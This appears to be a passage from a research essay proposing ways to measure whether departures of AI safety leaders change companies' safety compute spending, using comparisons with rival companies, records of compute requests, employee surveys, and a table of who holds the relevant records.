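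Researchers could start by comparing a company's safety spending before and after its chief executive or head of safety leaves. Suppose safety's share of compute falls from 5% to 3% at that company, and from 5% to 4% at its rivals over the same months. If the company would otherwise have followed its rivals, the departure explains one percentage point of the two-point fall. Under the single-actor model, this extra fall should usually be close to zero.

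A low budget in the months after Leike resigned might reflect the shortage that made him leave, not his absence. Departures for illness or family reasons would be better evidence, as in the studies of chief executives. If a rival hires the person who left, and the old employer's share falls by one point while the new employer's rises by one, comparing the two companies gives an effect of two points, twice the true effect on either.

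There are also very few companies to compare. If five companies are otherwise alike, the one that loses its head of safety has a 1 in 5 chance of having the largest fall in safety investment by luck. The chance of this happening after all of three separate departures is 1 in 125, so that pattern would be more convincing.

This design could also test group agency. Some safety teams have to argue for their chips every quarter, while others might have a written rule that guarantees them a share. If spending fell after a departure only where there was no such rule, the rule would explain why spending was stable at one company and not at another.

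An analyst could also list each request for compute with its size, the team that made it, the person who decided and the result. Suppose one head of research approves 80% of requests from product teams and 60% from safety teams. The next head, with the same supply of chips and the same rivals, approves 80% and 30%. That would be strong evidence that the person mattered, unless the safety teams had started requesting compute for less useful work. If both heads approved 80% and 30%, the job or the competition would be a more likely explanation.

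Records of what teams requested and what was approved could mislead because people adapt to refusals. A team that wants 100 chips but expects to get 10 may ask for 10, and its approval rate will look perfect. Analysts should therefore also collect the plans teams wrote before they knew their budgets.

Repeated surveys of the same employees could show whether opinion inside a company changes before its spending does. The surveys would have to follow the same people because turnover alone can change the results. If 60 of 100 employees want to slow down and 14 of the others leave, support rises to about 70% although nobody has changed their mind. Timing would help to show whether staff put pressure on executives or both groups responded to the same evidence. If staff became worried in March, executives became worried in June, and the company delayed a model in July, staff influence would be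 plausible. If everyone became worried in the week after an accident, the accident would be the better explanation. Someone outside the company should run the surveys, because employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may not trust their employer with honest answers.

### Who has the records

| Record | Who holds it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requests and approvals | The companies | Mostly what former staff have told reporters |
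| Safety budgets and staffing | The companies | Occasional figures and LinkedIn profiles |
| Internal messages | The companies, and courts after a lawsuit | What lawyers, directors and leakers selected |
| Filmed interviews | Palisade | 12 of 22 |
| Survey answers | AI Impacts and other surveyors | Published results |
| Political donations | The Federal Election Commission | Donors' names, employers and amounts |

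Outsiders can't see the records that bear most directly on spending. OpenAI's quarterly compute reviews must have produced some of these records in 2023 and 2024, but the company may not have recorded the requests it refused, because managers can turn down a colleague in conversation.

Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators may see some of this material, but they would usually have to keep it confidential, and most of them want to know whether a model is safe, not who won an internal dispute over chips. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose how much work they delegate to AI only voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures. They want CAISI, the US government's testing center, to set a minimum standard for reporting it. That standard could also cover safety's share of compute each quarter, which would make the comparison of departures possible. The companies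 would first have to agree on what to count, because one that included its monitoring of agents could report a much higher share than a rival that didn't, even if the two spent the same.
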